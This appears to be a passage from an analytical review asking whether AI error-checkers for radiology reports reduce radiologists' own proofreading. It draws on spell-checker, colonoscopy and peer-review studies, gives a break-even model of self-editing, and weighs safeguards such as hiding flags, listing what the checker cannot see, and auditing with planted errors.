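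Nobody appears to have answered the question since. Marrocchio and Sverzellati's 2025 editorial listed time spent proofreading among the effects still to be measured, and in 2026 RSNA was still reporting their call for a thorough evaluation before hospitals adopt such models. This year's tests by Wang and colleagues, Shen and colleagues, and Zhou and colleagues measured how well the software finds errors, so they can't show whether radiologists' own editing changed. In Wuhan, some radiologists said *RadCLARE*'s reminders had made them more careful, but nobody checked whether they had.

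The suspicion that people check less when software helps them is older than language models. In *The Warnings Going Unheeded* (Diagnostic Imaging, 2018), the radiologist Eric Postal complained about software that fills in parts of a report automatically and sometimes gets them wrong, for instance by listing five X-ray views of the spine when there were only three. Postal argued that proofreading the automatic text properly takes at least as long as dictating it, so radiologists who save time are probably checking less. An AI checker leaves the radiologist's own words in place, but any time it saves could also come from less careful reading.

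### Proofreading a letter with Word's checker on and off

Dennis Galletta, an information systems professor at the Katz Business School in Pittsburgh, and colleagues published the closest experiment in 2005. They asked 65 students to correct a business letter in Microsoft Word, 37 with the spelling and grammar checker on and 28 with it off. They also divided the students into stronger and weaker writers based on their admissions test scores.

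Word flagged five of the letter's ten errors and five correct passages. Its sensitivity and PPV on these items were therefore both 50%.

Correct flags mostly helped the weaker writers, who caught up with the stronger ones. The stronger writers gained little because they already found most of these errors themselves.

With the checker on, the stronger writers left nearly twice as many of the errors that Word missed in the letter as they did with it off, and they did no better than the weaker writers. One of these errors was "role-out" for "roll-out". Speech recognition makes the same kind of mistake, where the wrong word is spelled correctly and sounds right.

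Students with the checker on introduced errors into more correct passages than students without it, because of false flags. These flags misled students with higher and lower verbal skill about equally, with no significant difference between them.

The San Mateo Daily Journal reported average error totals for the 33 undergraduates in the experiment. Stronger writers averaged 5 errors without the checker and 16 with it, and weaker writers averaged 12.3 and 17. The letter had only 15 test items, so the averages of 16 and 17 must include something else, perhaps mistakes the students introduced. The researchers also chose how many of Word's flags would be wrong, so no total from this letter can show whether the checker helps with ordinary writing.

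Galletta and colleagues concluded that the stronger writers had stopped looking for errors because they trusted Word to find them. That would be complacency, but the researchers measured only the corrected letters, not how the students read. The coloured underlines might instead have drawn the students' eyes to the marked passages and away from the rest. Hiding a report checker's flags until the radiologist has finished reading would prevent that distraction, but it would do less to prevent complacency, because the radiologist would still know that the checker would run.

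Radiologists might do better than the students, who were correcting someone else's letter with nothing at stake. But radiologists are much more like the stronger writers than the weaker ones, and the stronger writers' performance fell more on the errors that Word missed.

### Editing text that AI has drafted

Some newer AI systems write draft reports for radiologists to correct. If radiologists overlook errors in these drafts, they might also overlook errors in a draft that a checker has passed.

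Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, tested simulated AI drafts on 20 chest CT scans. Three readers, one certified radiologist and two trainees, started some reports from a standard template and others from an AI draft. The researchers had put one to three errors into half of the drafts. With the drafts, the median time per report fell from 573 to 435 seconds. An experienced radiologist found an average of 0.27 clinically significant errors per report in those that began as AI drafts, and 0.38 in those that began from the template.

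Those averages amount to about 8 errors in 30 reports and 11 errors in 29. Numbers this small are compatible with anything from roughly 70% fewer serious errors to 75% more.

The comparison also favoured the drafts. GPT-4 had written them from the findings in the original reports, so a draft without planted errors gave the reader the right answer, while the template described everything as normal. Readers could have checked the drafts less carefully and still made fewer mistakes. The number of planted errors they left in would be a better measure of their care, but Acosta and colleagues don't report it. Four of the seven researchers work part-time for a company that develops radiology AI.

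The software highlighted every abnormal finding in a draft, whether or not it was correct, so invented findings stood out but nothing marked where a real one had been left out. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from conversations, says omissions may be particularly hard to spot because the clinician has to recognise what isn't there.

A different design suggests a few words at a time, in grey, as the radiologist types. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* (Pellegrini, Özsoy and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists reported 50 X-rays with and without these suggestions. They accepted 59% of the suggestions. Writing time fell by 8% on average, a difference that could be due to chance, but the radiologist who accepted the largest share of suggestions saved 27% of their writing time, and the one who accepted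 the smallest share became slightly slower.

To check quality, Pellegrini and colleagues used software to compare the main findings with those in the original reports. Agreement was 0.37 with AI and 0.40 without, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and this difference could also be due to chance. The radiologist who accepted the fewest suggestions had the largest drop, which would be unexpected if uncritical acceptance were the cause. The researchers planted no errors, so they could not test whether the radiologists accepted wrong suggestions.

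The largest time saving comes from *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), which describes a model that drafts CT reports. Radiologists said that reading a scan and preparing the report took 13 minutes on average with the draft and 26 without. They also said they had reviewed each case carefully by themselves and missed nothing. Nobody has confirmed this, and the researchers left accuracy and safety for later studies.

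Clinicians' impressions of time saved aren't always reliable. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In trials with real patients, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they sent. Many felt the drafts reduced their burden, but measured time savings were inconsistent. According to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), doctors may spend longer editing a reply than they would writing one.

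Frequent editing is some evidence that clinicians don't approve whatever the software writes. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* reports that clinicians often corrected details that could change the meaning of a note, such as names, drug doses and test results. But a record of their edits shows only the errors they noticed. To find the ones they missed, somebody would have to compare the final note with what happened in the consultation.

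### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence that doctors come to depend on AI is from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021, the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. As part of a trial, it was on some days and off others, at random.

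The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Before, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The fall remained significant after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. But the number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy did not change, so the loss was mainly in less serious growths.

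Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they worked without AI. Robert Wachter, a physician who writes about AI in medicine, told Scientific American that even highly skilled professionals might get worse at their jobs as they come to depend on AI.

Venet Osmani suggests another explanation in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025): the doctors may have been tired or rushed, because the number of colonoscopies, counting those done with and without AI, nearly doubled from 795 to 1,382. But Poland had suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which gave the centres room for patients from their waiting lists. So the doctors may have been no busier than before, and their patients may have been different.

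A change in patients could explain much of the result. With the AI on, the doctors found an adenoma in 25.3% of patients. That is also below the earlier 28.4%, even though a randomised trial had found that the same software raised detection by about a fifth. The difference could be due to chance, but if the later patients had fewer adenomas, detection would have dropped both with and without AI. The later patients were a little younger, and the researchers adjusted for age only by splitting patients at 60.

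In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, the gastroenterologist Margaret Zhou (2025) also suspects that differences between the patients remain. Zhou adds that the researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent examining the bowel as they withdrew the camera. Shorter examinations would have been direct evidence that the doctors were searching less.

Osmani doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. A change of habit is the more relevant risk in report checking, because a radiologist is unlikely to forget how to proofread but could easily get used to doing it quickly.

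The Polish doctors knew the AI was off, whereas radiologists editing their own reports usually know the checker will run. Budzyń and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman that comes closer to the radiologists' situation. In a task based on mammography, people searched less thoroughly when they expected computer help, which is the effect Forman worries about in another setting. The missed cancers in Taib and colleagues' mammography experiment are weaker evidence of this effect, because those readers could see the AI's marks as they searched.

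### When colleagues check the reports

Extra checking can also make people more careful. In 2010, the six senior radiologists in the University of Chicago's chest section began marking errors in each other's dictated reports, according to Diagnostic Imaging. Each month, a colleague read 20 X-ray reports and five CT reports by each radiologist, deducted points for grammatical errors, typos and wrong words, and returned the marked reports. Every two months, the section discussed the errors and how to avoid them.

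The radiologists' average score was 86% at the start, 92% after the first meeting and 94% after the next two. The average time to finalise a report rose from 6 hours 15 minutes to 7 hours 21 minutes after the first meeting, and later fell to 6 hours 29 minutes. Rina Patel, who presented the project, said the longer time might reflect more careful proofreading but could also be due to holidays and a conference that left the section short of staff.

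The project was small, had no comparison group and used its own scoring system. But the scores improved right after the first meeting and stayed up, and Patel credited the reviews with making the radiologists proofread more carefully.

A checker might not have the same effect. In Chicago, the feedback arrived after the report was final, so radiologists could not count on a colleague to fix an error before the referring doctor saw it. A checker flags errors while the report can still be fixed, which gives radiologists less reason to avoid them. The Chicago radiologists also knew that somebody would see their mistakes, as did the South Carolina residents who received monthly emails.

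### How much self-editing could fall before reports got worse

How far self-editing could fall before signed reports got worse depends on four quantities:

- *s*₀, the share of errors that radiologists catch themselves when there is no checker
- *v*, the share of errors that the checker could detect in principle
- *c*, the share of those that it flags
- *a*, the share of correct flags that radiologists act on

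If radiologists with a checker catch a share *s* of the errors themselves, the share left in the signed reports is (1 − *s*)(1 − *vca*). Without a checker, it is 1 − *s*₀. The two are equal when *s* falls to

$$s^{*} = 1 - \frac{1 - s_0}{1 - vca}$$

Suppose self-editing catches 80% of errors, the checker flags 80% of the rest and radiologists act on 90% of the correct flags. Both 80% figures are close to the results in Gertz and colleagues' test, where both specialists and trainees caught 80% of the errors. The 90% is a guess, slightly above the 84% of errors that radiologists corrected in Minn, Zandieh and Filice's study.

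If self-editing catches 80% of errors, 20 of every 100 would reach the signed reports without a checker. Fewer than 6 would with a checker, if self-editing stayed the same. Self-editing would have to fall to about 29% before 20 errors got through again.

This calculation assumes the checker could detect any error, but a text-only checker can't detect a mistake that is consistent throughout the report. The table shows the results if the checker can't detect 20 of the 100 errors.

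| Self-editing catches | Checker | Detectable errors left | Invisible errors left | Total left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | No | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| 80% | Yes | 4.5 | 4 | 8.5 |
| 65% | Yes | 7.8 | 7 | 14.8 |
| 50% | Yes | 11.2 | 10 | 21.2 |
| 29% | Yes | 15.9 | 14.2 | 30.1 |

The break-even point is now about 53%. If self-editing falls to 50%, total errors rise only slightly, from 20 without a checker to 21 with one, but invisible errors rise from 4 to 10. These may be more dangerous, because a referring doctor who sees "left" in one paragraph and "right" in another can telephone the radiologist, but has no such warning when the report is wrong throughout.

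The break-even point depends heavily on how many errors radiologists catch without a checker. The senior radiologists in Gertz and colleagues' test caught 89.3%, so they would break even at about 75%, a fall of only 14 or 15 percentage points. Radiologists who catch less than about 58% without a checker could stop proofreading altogether and their signed reports would still contain fewer errors. The best proofreaders therefore have the least room to relax, and in Galletta's experiment the search for unflagged errors suffered most among the best writers.

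Nobody knows how carefully most radiologists check their reports without AI. The participants in Gertz and colleagues' test knew researchers were observing them, which may have made them more careful, and they were reading reports for errors rather than finishing their own work. In Kim and colleagues' test on head CT reports, human readers caught only 33% to 69% of the factual errors.

The model also assumes that self-editing and the checker miss errors independently. If the errors that radiologists miss are also harder for the software to catch, the checker will flag fewer than 80% of them, and a smaller drop in self-editing will be enough to cancel its benefit. Self-editing can drop further before that happens if complacency mainly affects the typing mistakes that the checker catches easily.

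The model also leaves out false flags. If the AI caught 16 of the 20 remaining errors at the three-step o3 design's PPV of 16%, it would also raise 84 false flags. If radiologists accepted 5% of those and each change introduced a mistake, the reports would gain about four new errors. With self-editing unchanged and no invisible errors, nearly 10 errors would remain instead of fewer than 6. At Qwen3's PPV of 90%, there would be only about two false flags, so the effect would be negligible.

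### Holding flags back until the radiologist has proofread

The simplest safeguard is to hide all flags until the radiologist has finished editing the draft. Until then, the radiologist doesn't know which lines the checker has passed, so has to read the whole draft, and no underlines draw attention away from the rest. Budzyń and colleagues recommend research on similar methods, known as *cognitive forcing*, which make people think for themselves before they rely on a machine.

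Even if the checker held back its flags, the radiologist would still know it was about to run, and the experiment by Du-Crow and colleagues suggests that expecting help may be enough to weaken the search. Holding flags back would also do little to stop radiologists from accepting false ones. In Pesapane's mammography experiment, radiologists who committed to a rating first were almost as likely to follow the AI's wrong rating as those who hadn't.

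Software also can't easily tell whether someone has proofread a report. Radiologists could end up clicking a button marked "I have read this report" out of habit. The software could record how long the draft was open after dictation ended, but that wouldn't prove anyone had read it, and a compulsory delay would annoy radiologists who had already read carefully. The safeguard also gives up most of the time that a checker might save, so a department that bought one to shorten proofreading would have little reason to use it this way.

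### Telling radiologists what the checker cannot see

A checker that finds no errors could list what it checked. It might display "Sides compared within the report, but not with the images" instead of "No errors found". The radiologist could then concentrate on checking sides and measurements against the images, because the text alone can't confirm them.

In the worked example, suppose that self-editing falls to 50% for errors the checker can detect, but the message keeps it at 80% for those it can't. About 15 errors would remain, compared with 21 if self-editing fell to 50% for both. The message would turn a slight loss into a clear gain by maintaining self-editing for only a fifth of the errors.

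Radiologists might not read such a message, since one that appears on every report is easy to stop noticing. It might work better if it changed with the report and listed, for example, the three measurements the radiologist should compare with the images. Galletta and colleagues considered warning labels for spelling checkers but thought software companies were unlikely to add them.

The message would also have to mention errors that the checker looks for but often misses. GPT-4 found 78% of the side errors in Gertz and colleagues' test, while senior radiologists found 91% and trainees 89%. "Sides checked" would be technically true, but a radiologist who read it could skip a check that people do better. Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues caution that a model's fluency doesn't make it clinically safe. A department would need to test the checker on each type of error to keep the message accurate.

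### Auditing with planted errors

A department could measure self-editing directly by inserting a few known errors into drafts and recording whether radiologists correct them before the checker runs. Some could be errors the checker can't detect, which flag counts don't include.

The department would need about 40 planted errors in each period to detect a fall from 80% to 50% in the share that radiologists catch. Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% would take nearly 300. The department could pool results from several radiologists to reach these numbers, but then it might not notice that one of them had stopped proofreading.

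Planting errors in real reports is risky. The software would have to remove any that the radiologist missed before releasing the report, and a fault could send a false finding to a patient's doctor. Radiologists would also have to agree to the audit, and knowing about it might make them more careful, which would be safer but less typical of ordinary work. Practising on old reports would also be safer, but radiologists would then be looking for errors in somebody else's report instead of checking their own.

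The errors planted in an audit also have to be clinically significant. In *RadMatch* (2026), researchers planted errors in radiology reports and intended every one to be significant. Four radiologists judged 71% of the false findings insignificant, often because the finding was benign. If an audit used errors like these, radiologists might score low only because they ignored trivial ones. Having radiologists approve each error beforehand would help.

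Peer review like Chicago's doesn't require planted errors. Colleagues could read drafts saved just before the checker ran and count the real errors that self-editing had left. If 5% of drafts contained an error and colleagues read 25 drafts per radiologist each month, they would find one or two errors per radiologist, or seven or eight across a section of six. At that rate, it would take most of a year to notice anything but a large change.
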